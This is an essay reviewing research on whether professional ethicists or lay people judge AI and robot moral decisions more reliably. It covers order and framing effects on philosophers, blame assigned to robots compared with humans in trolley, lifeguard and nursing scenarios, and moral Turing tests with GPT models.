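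Based on earlier work, the researchers tentatively expected the deed to matter most, then the agent, then the consequence, and the average differences followed that order. So philosophers seem to consider the same three things as lay people and to give the most weight to what the person did. This is the best evidence from everyday driving that the two groups reason alike, but it is indirect, because no lay group rated these scenarios and the researchers had not tested the model on traffic before. Even if lay people showed the same pattern, they could still rate every version two points higher than the philosophers did.

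More surprisingly, the researchers found no significant difference between philosophers who favoured different moral theories. They had expected virtue ethicists to give more weight to character, deontologists to conduct and utilitarians to outcomes. They grouped participants by asking how much people's motives, their respect for obligations and the happiness or suffering they cause matter to morality. Of the participants, 159 leaned towards virtue ethics, 78 towards utilitarianism and 37 towards deontology, the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's. The researchers suggest that people with rival theories may share "a potential universal core" of intuitions about traffic, and that this strengthens the case for broad agreement in society.

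If this is right, the pill-sorting surveys may exaggerate how much ethicists disagree. Asking an ethicist to speak for Kant and then for utilitarianism invites contrasting answers. Her own view may be closer to the views of her colleagues and lay people.

The evidence for a universal core is weak, though. The study had only 37 deontologists across eight versions of a story, or about five per version, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Each participant gave only two ratings, too few to work out how they weighted three separate elements. Participants were also sorted only roughly into groups. Those labelled virtue ethicists scored outcomes at 5.93 out of 7, higher than those labelled utilitarians (5.53), so a "virtue ethicist" here was mostly someone who thought everything mattered. Agreement among philosophers also would not show that the public agrees with them.

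The cat scenario did not work well either. In a separate analysis, the researchers' statistical model explained about 8% of the variation in its ratings, compared with about 49% for the school run, and they dropped the cat scenario from the later analysis. The findings therefore depend mostly on one story about a yellow light. That story involves a human driver with a personality and a record as a good or bad parent, which a driverless car does not have.

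### The German rule against distinctions by age

The clearest documented conflict between an expert body and the public is over whom a driverless car should spare. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction based on personal features, such as age, when a crash is unavoidable. In the Moral Machine experiment, however, participants spared the young in about three in four choices between young and old characters.

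The commission forbids cars from acting on the public's strong preference about age, but is closer to the public's two other strong preferences. Awad and colleagues note that it puts human life above animal life, which the public strongly supports. Its rules also leave open the possibility of programming cars to reduce the total number of people hurt, which the public clearly wants.

The forced choice on the website doesn't fully explain the conflict. Users could not answer that age should make no difference, but if they had all ignored age, their choices would have averaged out to no preference. The forced choice may still have made the preference look stronger. Many people might use age only to break a tie, when the car will kill one person either way and nothing else separates them. In exactly that situation, the website records their answers the same way as those of people with a firm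 preference. The commission's rule forbids using age even to break a tie, so it would still conflict with these people's views, but much more narrowly than the figure of three in four suggests.

The two sides were also answering different questions. Website users said what a car should do in a particular crash, while the commission was deciding what manufacturers may program into every car in the country. Someone can agree with both, hoping that the child survives but not wanting the state to approve software that counts an old woman's life for less.

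The commission's rule is better evidence of what one group of experts could agree to publish than of what ethicists in general believe. The commission included lawyers, engineers and people from industry as well as philosophers, and its rules had to fit German law. Many utilitarians would side with the public, so the dispute was not simply between ethicists and lay people.

### Features of a case that go with agreement

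Ethicists and lay people most plausibly agree that serious physical risk makes a robot's deception less acceptable. In every survey so far, lay people have been less willing to accept deception in the dangerous scenarios, and the ethicists attributed the same caution to most of the frameworks. Confidence in this pattern should be moderate for lay people and low for ethicists, because the evidence on ethicists comes from a single survey of 22 people, who were reporting what theories imply and not necessarily their own views. Both groups might also agree that lying about pills is worse than losing a game on purpose and still disagree about whether a robot may ever lie about pills.

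Ethicists and lay people also seem likely to agree when a person's intentions, conduct and results are all good or all bad. Philosophers gave their highest ratings to well-meaning drivers who obeyed the rules and their lowest to those with bad intentions who broke them, and studies of the same model with lay people suggest a similar pattern. Cases that mix good and bad elements leave more room for disagreement because people have to decide how much each element counts. This is a reasonable inference from separate studies of the two groups, but none of these studies gave both groups the same driving cases.

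Lay people disagree among themselves when little is at stake. About half of the answers in the 2023 surveys accepted a robot deceiving a child in a board game, so an ethicist who approved of it would agree with only about half the public. In such cases, asking whether experts and lay people disagree makes little sense unless a study reports how opinion is distributed within each group.

Ethicists and lay people are most likely to conflict openly when a decision depends on who the affected person is, especially where the main moral theories also conflict. There is firm evidence that experts and the public can disagree about age, because their stated positions are incompatible. How often ethicists and lay people would disagree about a care robot is much less certain. Such a robot will seldom have to choose between two lives, but it may well have to decide whether to treat a 70-year-old differently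 from a child.

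## Whether ethicists judge more reliably

When ethicists and lay people disagree about a robot's decision, a researcher will want to know whose judgement is better. Ethicists might be less swayed by irrelevant details, such as the wording of a question. They might also agree with one another more than lay people do, or be right more often.

Researchers can measure how much wording influences moral judgments and how much people agree without settling any moral dispute. If an ethicist approves of an act described as saving five people but condemns the same act described as killing one, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, assuming, as most people do, that the wording makes no moral difference. Measuring agreement only requires counting verdicts. But nobody can check validity, meaning how often ethicists are right, without an agreed set of correct answers.

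Disagreement within a panel limits how many of the members can be right. If a panel splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question with one right answer, at most 60% of its members are right.

### Order effects in philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which people read moral cases changes their verdicts. They compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. One pair of cases came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway vehicle so that it kills one person instead of five, and in Push, the bystander saves the five by pushing someone into its path.

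Among philosophers, 54% of those who read Switch first gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 73% of those who read Push first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for people outside universities. People seem to have fairly settled views about pushing and much less settled ones about the switch, so those who have just condemned the push tend to rate the switch lower to match.

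Defenders of philosophers could object that the participants answered too fast, or never formed an opinion on these cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, designed a second study to address such objections. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

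Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from the good side of the scale to the bad side. Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The study was large enough to detect even a small difference between philosophers and the other participants in how much order affected their ratings, and it found none.

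The instruction to reflect roughly doubled the time people took, to a median of 98 seconds on the first case. It also made them less likely to rate the two acts alike (39% did, compared with 54% of the others). But neither the instruction, nor claiming expertise on these problems, nor having held a stable opinion beforehand made people less sensitive to the order of the cases. Among the ethics specialists, the share who rated the acts alike rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, while among the remaining philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance (p = 0.06), but it does not suggest that order affected them less.

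### Framing effects in philosophers

The same participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody, so both would save 200 on average. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die". A second story, about a nuclear accident, offered the same kind of choice with the same two wordings, and the figures below combine the two stories.

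Philosophers chose the gamble 79% of the time when the options mentioned deaths and 32% of the time when they mentioned people saved. Other academics chose it 83% and 43% of the time. The wording changed the philosophers' rate by 47 percentage points and the other academics' rate by 40, a difference that chance could easily explain.

One objection is that the two wordings don't mean quite the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should have the same effect whether a story comes first or second. But when a story came second, answers moved towards those people give under the opposite wording, as if the previous story were still influencing them.

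A more serious objection is that two programmes that save the same number of people on average may be equally good. Someone who sees little difference between them can let the wording decide without making a moral mistake. This would explain why the effect is so large, and it suggests that wording might matter less when one option is clearly better. It doesn't explain the order effects so easily, because a participant who rates the switch as good in one order and bad in the other is doing more than choosing between equally good options.

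General principles were affected too, though less consistently. In the 2012 study, philosophers who had read Switch first were more likely (62% versus 46%) to accept the doctrine of double effect, according to which using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. The second study did not reproduce this, but it found that philosophers' views on whether it is better or worse to harm someone face to face depended on whether they had just read about a push or about a lever that drops a victim through a trapdoor. If ethicists write a robot's rules, the principles they choose may therefore be open to the same influences as their verdicts.

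These studies relied on philosophers' own reports of their expertise. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) instead used a validated test of knowledge about the free-will debate. Extraversion influenced people's judgements about freedom and responsibility even among those with verified expertise.

### "You" or "he" in the question

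In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) varied who performs the act in a moral dilemma. In their first experiment, a visitor to a small town finds soldiers about to execute twenty captives. The captain offers to free the others if the visitor shoots one. The visitor was "you" for some participants and "Jim" for others, and all participants said whether the visitor was morally obliged to shoot. The participants were 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers with doctorates.

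In the second experiment, 49 philosophers said whether it was permissible for "you" or "John" to throw the switch in the trolley problem. The undergraduate figures for that case come from an earlier study, *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 2008).

| Answered yes | Undergraduates, "you" | Undergraduates, "he" | Philosophers, "you" | Philosophers, "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
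| Obliged to shoot one captive | 19% | 53% | 36% | 9% |
| Permitted to throw the switch | 65% | 90% | 89% | 64% |

Both groups' answers shifted when the pronoun changed, but in opposite directions. The undergraduates were more willing to let someone else kill, while the philosophers were more willing to do it themselves. Tobia and colleagues consider the reply that "you" reflects a relevant difference, such as philosophers' confidence in their own motives. They answer that a defender would have to show that philosophers believe this about themselves and that the belief is true.

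The result is fragile, however. For the switch case, the near-even split of philosophers that fits the published percentages is 27 asked about themselves, of whom 24 said yes, and 22 asked about John, of whom 14 said yes. Those counts give a p-value of about 0.046, and one more yes about John would have raised it above 0.05. Tobia, Chapman and Stich found the pattern again in a follow-up, along with an effect of the smell of a cleaning product. But Cova and colleagues failed to reproduce the undergraduate result in 2018, and a later experiment with ethicists found no effect of the pronoun in either group.

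### Five biases in ethicists and lay people

That later experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), is the best comparison with ordinary lay people. Its expert group included only people with a graduate degree in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics. Horvath and Wiegmann preregistered the design and tested five known biases, using a different story for each.

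In the Focus story, a shark is heading for five swimmers. Carl can divert it by making noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. All participants read the same description. Some then rated the claim that Carl should make loud noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others rated a claim that ended with the fisherman being killed. The other stories included the disease problem, a version of the "you" or "he" test, and a test of whether adding an extra option changes how people rate the original ones.

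Across all five stories, the manipulations swayed both groups. They swayed lay people a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease problem had the largest effect and was the only story that clearly influenced ethicists on its own. Lay people were also clearly influenced by the wording in Focus.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, a preprint by Wiegmann and Horvath (2020), reports that ethicists were less biased in two of the five stories, Focus and the disease problem. Wiegmann later acknowledged that only the difference in the disease problem survives a correction for running five tests (p = 0.006), though he would still bet that the difference in Focus would replicate. The experiment therefore supports a modest advantage for ethicists on one or two biases, and Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted which ones by reflection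 alone.

Horvath and Wiegmann's result conflicts with the 2015 study, in which philosophers did no better than others on the disease problem. The reason may be that Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other highly educated academics, whereas Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with lay people. University training in any subject might make people somewhat less susceptible to the effects of wording, in which case an ethicist would have the same advantage over the public as a chemist. The response formats also differed, with participants choosing between programmes in one study and rating a claim in the other. Schwitzgebel asked whether the two results might lie within sampling error of each other, and nobody has run the study that would settle the question. Education does not seem to help with order effects, because people outside universities did no worse on those in the 2012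 study.

Researchers choosing people to assess a robot's decisions usually choose between ethicists and the public, so comparing ethicists with lay people matters more than comparing them with other graduates. But if other graduates share ethicists' advantage over lay people, it would be wrong to credit that advantage to training in ethics.

*Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that adding irrelevant alternatives to the push case made pushing seem more acceptable, in an experiment that included both lay people and moral philosophers. By contrast, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* describes an experimental philosopher who expected intuitions to be unstable across demographic groups and situations but did not find this. If ordinary people's intuitions are mostly stable, ethicists have less room to improve on them.

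### How far ethicists agree with one another

Philosophers are divided about moral theory. Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* and analysed the answers in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). When respondents were asked to choose between deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, none of the three had majority support. But a clear majority said that one ought to use the switch to turn the vehicle in the trolley problem.

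Philosophers who disagree about theory can still agree about a case, because they reject theories that condemn too many acts that nearly everyone accepts. The remaining theories give similar answers in ordinary cases. In the trolley problem, a consequentialist throws the switch because fewer people die. A deontologist can do so too, on the ground that the one death is a side effect. The theories give different answers about pushing a heavy person in front of the trolley to save the others. A simple consequentialist should approve, but according to *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, most moral philosophers think it is wrong.

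The study of everyday driving found no significant difference between philosophers who favoured rival theories, though it could easily have missed one. Together these results suggest that an ethicist's theory is a poor predictor of her verdict on an ordinary case. A researcher who chooses a Kantian, a utilitarian and a virtue ethicist for a panel may get less varied verdicts than expected.

Agreement on the trolley problem doesn't imply agreement in general. About 60% of the philosophers in the 2015 study accepted the doctrine of double effect. Two of them picked at random would agree on whether to accept it about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected if each had answered by flipping a coin.

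It is more useful to ask whether ethicists agree with each other more than lay people do, but there is little direct evidence on this. A rough calculation from the disease and nuclear stories suggests that two philosophers who read the same wording would make the same choice about 62% of the time, compared with 61% for two other academics. Both figures are averages over the two wordings. These were philosophers in general, not just ethicists, and the stories may have had no best answer, but the figures show no sign that philosophical training makes people agree more.

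Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* quotes Bourget and Chalmers, who note that philosophers appeal to the spread of opinion in their field to justify which views deserve to be taken seriously. Anyone who screens public preferences through established moral theories does the same. The respondents to their survey came mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia, so which theories count as established partly reflects where those philosophers work.

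### Whether ethicists are right more often

Peter Singer wrote *Moral experts* in 1972 against philosophers such as C. D. Broad, who thought telling people what they ought to do was not part of a moral philosopher's job. Singer replied that philosophers' training and time to think should make their conclusions sounder.

David Archard argues that philosophers cannot claim to know better than ordinary people about morality, because they build and test their theories against common-sense moral judgements, which everyone has. This is a good reason for modesty, but it doesn't rule out expertise. Ordinary moral judgements conflict with each other, and somebody who has spent years working out which ones fit together may know something that the people who hold them do not.

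The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that anyone trying to identify ethics experts also lacks an independent way to check their judgments. Observers will count an ethicist as reliable only if they agree with her. Tobia and colleagues similarly write that most methods philosophers like for assessing moral claims themselves appeal to moral intuitions.

The missing check also affects how ethicists learn. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, argue that people become experts by adjusting to accurate feedback, and that high moral expertise is unlikely to develop without it. Unlike a chess player, who loses the game after a blunder, an ethicist who gives bad advice may never find out, or may learn the consequences and still think the advice was right. Colleagues do criticize her arguments, so we would expect her to improve more at arguing than at reaching the right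 verdict.

According to *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021), the dominant view is that philosophers understand moral questions better than other people but are not better judges of what is right. The article calls this inconsistent, because a person who understands a problem better should, other things being equal, also judge it better. Most respondents in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* also thought that the two abilities go together. But other things may not be equal, since an ethicist may see every consideration in a case and still weigh them badly, for instance because she has just read about a worse case.

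The best defence of ethicists is that the experiments measured the wrong thing. The expert Singer describes gathers facts, considers objections and changes her mind, while the participants in 2015 spent a minute or two on a paragraph. Asking mathematicians to guess in 60 seconds whether a theorem is true would be a similarly poor test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite some evidence that philosophers reason well. One study found them better than others at simple maths problems with an intuitive but wrong answer, and another found philosophy graduate students much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also admit that their own result surprised them, and they still expect order and wording to lose most of their influence at some higher level of expertise.

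This defence is plausible but untested. The reflection condition offers a little evidence against it, since extra thought changed people's opinions but left the order effect as large as before. A fair test would give ethicists and lay people a full case file and a week to discuss it, vary the wording between groups, and measure how much the wording still affected their judgments. This would test the kind of thinking Singer had in mind, though it would not show who was right either.

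### Inferences for a panel that rates robots

None of these experiments used a robot, so their results apply only by inference to a panel that rates robots' decisions. The effects might be smaller for such a panel, because many of a care robot's choices are less finely balanced than the disease problem. They might also be larger, because philosophers have discussed trolley problems for decades and have much less practice judging machines that flatter their users.

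If order affects judgments of robot cases as it does trolley cases, assessors who watch a robot lie about a misplaced heart pill and then about a vitamin will judge the vitamin lie more harshly than if they had seen it first. Two panels of equally good ethicists could then give the same robot noticeably different scores just because they watched the recordings in different orders. Shuffling the order for each assessor would help, but random orders may be poorly balanced in a panel of five, and ethicists are harder to recruit than survey respondents. Researchers could balance the orders deliberately and report the results for each order.

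The setting may also affect experts' judgments. In *Malleable Morality*, Simana (2023) argues that the experts who advise governments on health policy may be guided mainly by intuitions that respond, often subconsciously, to the people and circumstances around them. If so, a panel judging a robot might be more forgiving at the manufacturer's offices than in a care home.

These studies give little reason to expect ethicists to be more consistent than lay people when scoring a large number of recordings quickly. Ethicists look more useful in a slower procedure, in which they can ask a care worker how often trainees give up, write down their reasons and revise their verdict after hearing objections. Researchers should still check whether that verdict is stable. The medication-reminder study recorded one rating per result from each of its two ethicists, which measures how far they agreed but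 not whether either would have given the same score a month later. Researchers could test this easily by showing ethicists some of the same decisions again, in a new order and with different wording.

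## Whether assessors judge the decision or the machine

An assessor who condemns a care robot for lying about a pill may object to the lie itself, or only to a robot telling it. Researchers can separate the two objections by describing the same act to two groups, telling one that a human did it and the other that a machine did. If the groups' verdicts differ, the difference is due to who they were told performed the act. But unlike the order of the questions, who performed an act can be a good reason to judge it differently.

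### Blame for acting and for standing by

Bertram Malle and colleagues studied this in 2015 with a version of the trolley problem. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports that people blamed a human more for sacrificing one person to save four than for doing nothing, and blamed a robot more for doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports instead that people in the 2015 study blamed the robot equally for both choices, and that the reversal between human and robot appeared in ratings of how wrong the choice was. In both accounts, only the human received more blame for intervening than for doing nothing.

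The 2016 paper reports three follow-up experiments with US online workers. In the first two, a train with failed brakes is about to kill four coal miners, and a repairman, a repair robot or an AI system can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. In the third, the agent can drop a heavy cart onto the track instead. Each participant read about one agent making one choice, said whether the choice was morally wrong, and set a slider to show how much blame the agent deserved, with higher numbers meaning more blame. Most versions included drawings, and the robot in the table is mechanical-looking except in the text-only row.

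| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with drawings | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a drawing | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the first experiment (633 people), the pattern appeared only with neutral wording and vanished when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner". The second and largest experiment (941 people) did not reproduce the pattern. Participants blamed the robot more for acting than for not acting, as they did the human. In the third (423 people), the published p-value for the text-only comparison is 0.031, but this matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.06, and the comparison with a drawing gave 0.08.

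The difference between humans and robots also depended on the question. It appeared in ratings of blame, but did not clearly appear in any of the three experiments when people said whether the choice was wrong. Malle and Scheutz regard wrongness as more a judgement of an action, and blame as more one of an agent. If so, people may have judged the decision in much the same way whether a human or a robot made it, but held the two responsible to different degrees. The yes-or-no question about wrongness is also less sensitive than a slider, so it could have missed a small difference.

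Between 23% and 36% of participants, depending on the experiment, said that an artificial agent was not a proper target of blame, and they often set the slider to zero. A low average therefore does not show whether participants thought the robot chose well or thought that blaming a robot makes no sense.

### Rescue robots and drunken boaters

In the mine, the only way to save more lives is to intervene. Because its owners installed the robot to do something, people may dislike it for standing idle, whatever they think about sacrificing one person for four. Sundvall and colleagues avoided this problem with a lifeguard who has to act either way. Two drunken people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, everyone falls into the cold water, and the lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two who caused the accident.

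The paper reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, but that total excludes the eighth, a web survey of about 19,000 people. In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the lifeguard's decision on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated a robot's decision 1.01 points higher when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the boaters. For a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance.

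The boaters' guilt explains most of this apparent conflict with the idea that people want robots to save as many lives as possible. The web survey, which the Finnish public broadcaster Yle hosted, asked only about a robot. When the boaters were drunk, saving the fisherman scored 6.32 for acceptability and saving the boaters scored 2.94. When a motor malfunction caused the crash instead, the scores were 4.93 and 5.10. The small preference for saving two innocent people over one is not very informative, because visitors chose to take part and answered the two versions in a fixed order, but these limitations are unlikely to explain the large effect of guilt.

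Two later experiments, one with 912 people from English-speaking countries and one with 811 Czech speakers, varied which party was drunk. When the lone fisherman was drunk, saving him meant rescuing fewer people and choosing the guilty party. Participants found this choice less acceptable from a robot lifeguard than from a human one, by 0.69 points in the first experiment and 0.76 in the second. When the lifeguard saved two drunken boaters, participants rated the robot about the same as the human in the first experiment and 0.40 points lower in the second. In the last experiment, with 915 people, both parties were drunk or both were sober. Participants rated the robot 0.49 points below the human for saving one person instead of two, and about the same for saving two.

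In the pooled experiments, a robot that rescued the guilty scored 0.29 standard deviations below a human who did the same. The gap was only 0.06 for rescuing the innocent, which is small enough to be chance. People seem to judge a robot more harshly than a human for a bad decision, but about the same for a good one.

Still, they mostly judged the decision. In the English-language experiment, saving the guilty instead of the innocent lowered acceptability by 2.32 points, averaged over human and robot lifeguards. That is more than three times the largest penalty for being a robot in the same experiment.

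### Nurses who override a patient's wishes

A similar pattern appears in a setting closer to the pill-sorting robot. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) uses a story set in 2035 in which a patient refuses medicine. A doctor has ordered the nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it, but the nurse has information suggesting that it is not absolutely necessary. The nurse then either forces the medicine on the patient or respects the refusal.

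In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, each scored from 1 to 7. When the nurse used force, the robot scored 0.97 points below the human. When the nurse respected the refusal, the two scored about the same. Three more experiments, with 981, 267 and 500 people, tested possible explanations:

- Describing the nurse as competent or incompetent changed the scores, but a robot that used force still did worse than a human by 0.58 points if competent and 0.68 if not.
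- If the patient was dead the next day from a sudden illness, participants rated every nurse lower, though the story didn't blame the nurse for the death. The robot's penalty for using force was 0.70 points if the patient died and 0.56 if the patient lived.
- Replacing the supervising doctor with an AI did not remove the penalty either.

Respecting the refusal also meant disobeying the doctor, so these participants preferred a robot that disobeyed an order to one that carried it out against the patient's will. This preference might surprise a designer who equates safety with obedience.

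The team also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about the robot that used force. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, some found the nurse worse, because a person would know what they were doing. Many others found the nurse less frightening, because a patient could ask her for a reason or for sympathy. A 73-year-old woman said a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

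About two-thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did. When they imagined a human nurse, about half held the nurse responsible. A resident who rated the robot's conduct as terrible might therefore be condemning the doctor.

### The robot's appearance

In the mine experiments, the mechanical robot and the humanoid one had the same written description, and only the drawings differed. In the first experiment, people blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for doing nothing than for acting. They blamed the humanoid 10.3 points more for acting than for doing nothing, and they also blamed the human more for acting. Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that looking human leads people to judge a robot as they would a person.

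But the direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (p = 0.11). People also blamed the AI system much as they would a human, although the drawings showed it as a stationary machine with no human features. This is a problem for the explanation, because a humanoid body can't be what made people treat the AI like a person. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people have no clear picture of an "AI" and fall back on their general sense of right and wrong.

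Sundvall and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Laakasuo's group in which people judged decisions by robots with human-like faces as less moral than the same decisions by humans or by plainer robots. This may be related to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel about a figure that looks almost human. In one of the rescue experiments, participants were hardest on an android with human-like independent thought when it saved the drunken boaters, and easier on a floating drone that only followed its programming. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the robots' minds, participants rated both robots lower for saving the boaters.

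Sundvall and colleagues suggest that the conflict may come from showing a human-like face in one case and a human-like shape in the other, or from asking about morality in one and blame in the other. We don't yet know whether a friendlier face would raise or lower the pill-sorting robot's moral scores.

### Moral answers in words

Assessors can judge a language model's answer without any sign of who wrote it. Participants did so in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Aharoni and colleagues (2024), and rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones. The researchers had asked undergraduates and GPT-4 why ten acts, such as a robbery at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. For each act, they used the best of 68 students' answers but GPT-4's first attempt. Participants then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers analysed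 responses from 286 of the 299 people who completed the survey, and only seven of the 286 guessed that the source was not human.

GPT-4 had a consistent but modest lead on seven qualities and no clear advantage in compassion, emotion or freedom from bias. Out of ten pairs, participants sided with GPT-4 about two more times than with the student, on average. GPT-4 was compared with first-year-level philosophy students, not ethicists. When both writers condemned an act, as with the robbery, participants were comparing explanations of the same verdict.

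The result changes when people think about who wrote the answer. In *The Moral Turing Test*, which shares its title with Bohn's article, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two models in OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 family. They then asked 230 new participants whether a human or an AI had written each answer they saw, and whether they agreed with its yes or no and with its reasons. Participants preferred the models' reasons in the most emotionally charged moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five. But they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, even after the researchers shortened one model's answers and added typing errors to make them look human.

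People can prefer a machine's arguments and still be biased against answers they think a machine wrote, so the two findings are compatible. But the second does not prove that believing a machine wrote an answer lowers agreement with it. Participants guessed the source themselves, and they may have attributed an answer to a machine because they found it cold or wrong. To rule this out, researchers would have to label the same answers "human" or "AI" at random.

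Both studies used models that are old by 2026 standards. Newer models may write better moral arguments or be harder to recognise, and public attitudes to AI may have shifted, so the sizes of these effects could be quite different now.

### Bias or a correct difference

People can judge a robot more harshly than a human without being prejudiced against it. A hospital can discipline a nurse who medicates an unwilling patient, but punishing a robot accomplishes nothing. A human lifeguard makes one decision, and people may partly excuse a bad one because the lifeguard was cold and frightened. A robot has no such excuse, and its decision is effectively a policy, because every robot with the same software would decide the same way. This could explain why participants were harsher mainly about robots' bad decisions, since a good decision needs no excuse. That is only a guess, though, and the same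 pattern would appear if people distrusted robots and took any bad decision as confirmation.

Researchers can tell the two apart by removing the supposed justification and checking whether people still judge the robot more harshly. The care-home residents worried that nobody could question the robot. Researchers could rewrite the nursing story so that the robot explains the order, calls the doctor when the patient objects, and works under a named person who is responsible for what it does. If people then judged it like a human nurse, their original verdict would look like a reasonable response to a real defect. If they still judged it more harshly, the residents' reason would not be the whole explanation. The nursing experiments have already removed incompetence as a justification, and people still judged the robot more harshly.

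Researchers can also change a detail that should not affect the verdict, such as how the robot is drawn. If participants reliably judged the same decision differently for two robots with the same abilities but different drawings, that would be good evidence of bias. But participants might take a humanoid body as a sign that the robot understands people better, so the researchers would need to ask them whether they did.

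A third approach is to show people both the human and the robot version. In the nursing experiments, each participant read about only one nurse, and Laakasuo and colleagues note that preferences might change if people compared the alternatives directly. Someone who sees that she scored the robot two points lower than the human for the same act can defend the difference or withdraw it. If most people withdrew it, they would be treating it as a mistake.

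The case for calling the difference a bias is stronger for written arguments. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a reader who can follow it has little reason to mark it down for coming from a machine. The adviser's track record and motives do matter when a reader has to take advice on trust.

The assessors in all these studies were lay people, including online workers, students, library visitors and care-home residents, so the results don't show whether ethicists would also judge robots differently from humans. Ethicists might be better at separating the act from the agent, since their training deals with that distinction. But the order and wording of scenarios sway philosophers about as much as other educated people, so a robot's face may sway them too.

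### Blinding, matched versions and varied appearance

The most direct remedy is blinding, or hiding from assessors whether a human or a machine made the decision. The comparative moral Turing test depends on it. Blinding is hard to maintain once people suspect a machine. When Aharoni and colleagues revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer, 80% of participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time. Seven in ten mentioned differences in word choice, and as many mentioned differences in length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told the model to be brief. Editing the answers to match would hide the source better, but assessors would then be judging something the machine did not write.

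Assessors cannot be blinded to the robot if they watch a small plastic humanoid make a happy gesture. A written account of the session could hide the robot, but it would leave out tone and timing. Blinding also removes information that may be relevant. If a robot nurse's inability to answer for its conduct is a good reason to judge it more strictly, blinded assessors will be too lenient. A care home needs to know whether the act is acceptable from this robot, while blinded assessors can only judge whether it would be acceptable from an unknown agent.

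Researchers can keep that information by using matched versions of a case, one with a human agent and one with a robot. They give each version to a different randomly chosen group and report both scores. A care home would then learn whether a poor score reflects the decision or the fact that a robot made it. But researchers would need about 190 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.29 standard deviations, the pooled figure for rescuing the guilty. That is feasible in an online survey but hardly with ethicists. Having each assessor judge both versions would reduce the number needed, but it would reveal the purpose of the study, and some people would give matching scores to look consistent.

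Identically worded scenarios can also be imperfectly matched, because assessors may assume that a human nurse has noticed the patient's distress and that a robot has not. Researchers can state what each agent knows and can do, then check whether assessors believed it.

Varying the robot's appearance guards against a verdict that depends on one body. Malle and Scheutz used drawings because real robots differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to know whether people are reacting to the face, the height or the voice. But drawings may not produce the unease people feel beside an actual machine. Each additional body also needs its own group of assessors. A care home that has already bought one model might do better to test that model thoroughly, since its residents will never encounter the others.

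## How the choice of assessor changes a test's result

Two research teams can test the same robot on the same cases and report very different scores because one asked ethicists and the other asked the public. The questions the teams ask and how they count the answers can change a score just as much.

### Two robots and two panels

The figures in this example are made up. In each of 100 pill-sorting cases, a robot can either give a trainee false encouragement or honestly report the trainee's mistake. A panel of ethicists prefers false encouragement in 20 cases. A lay panel prefers it in the same 20 cases and in 20 more. Robot A never deceives anyone, and robot B always does what the lay panel prefers.

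| Reference group | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 80% | 80% |
| Lay panel | 60% | 100% |

A care home that saw only the ethicists' scores would think the robots equally good, but one that saw only the lay scores would buy robot B.

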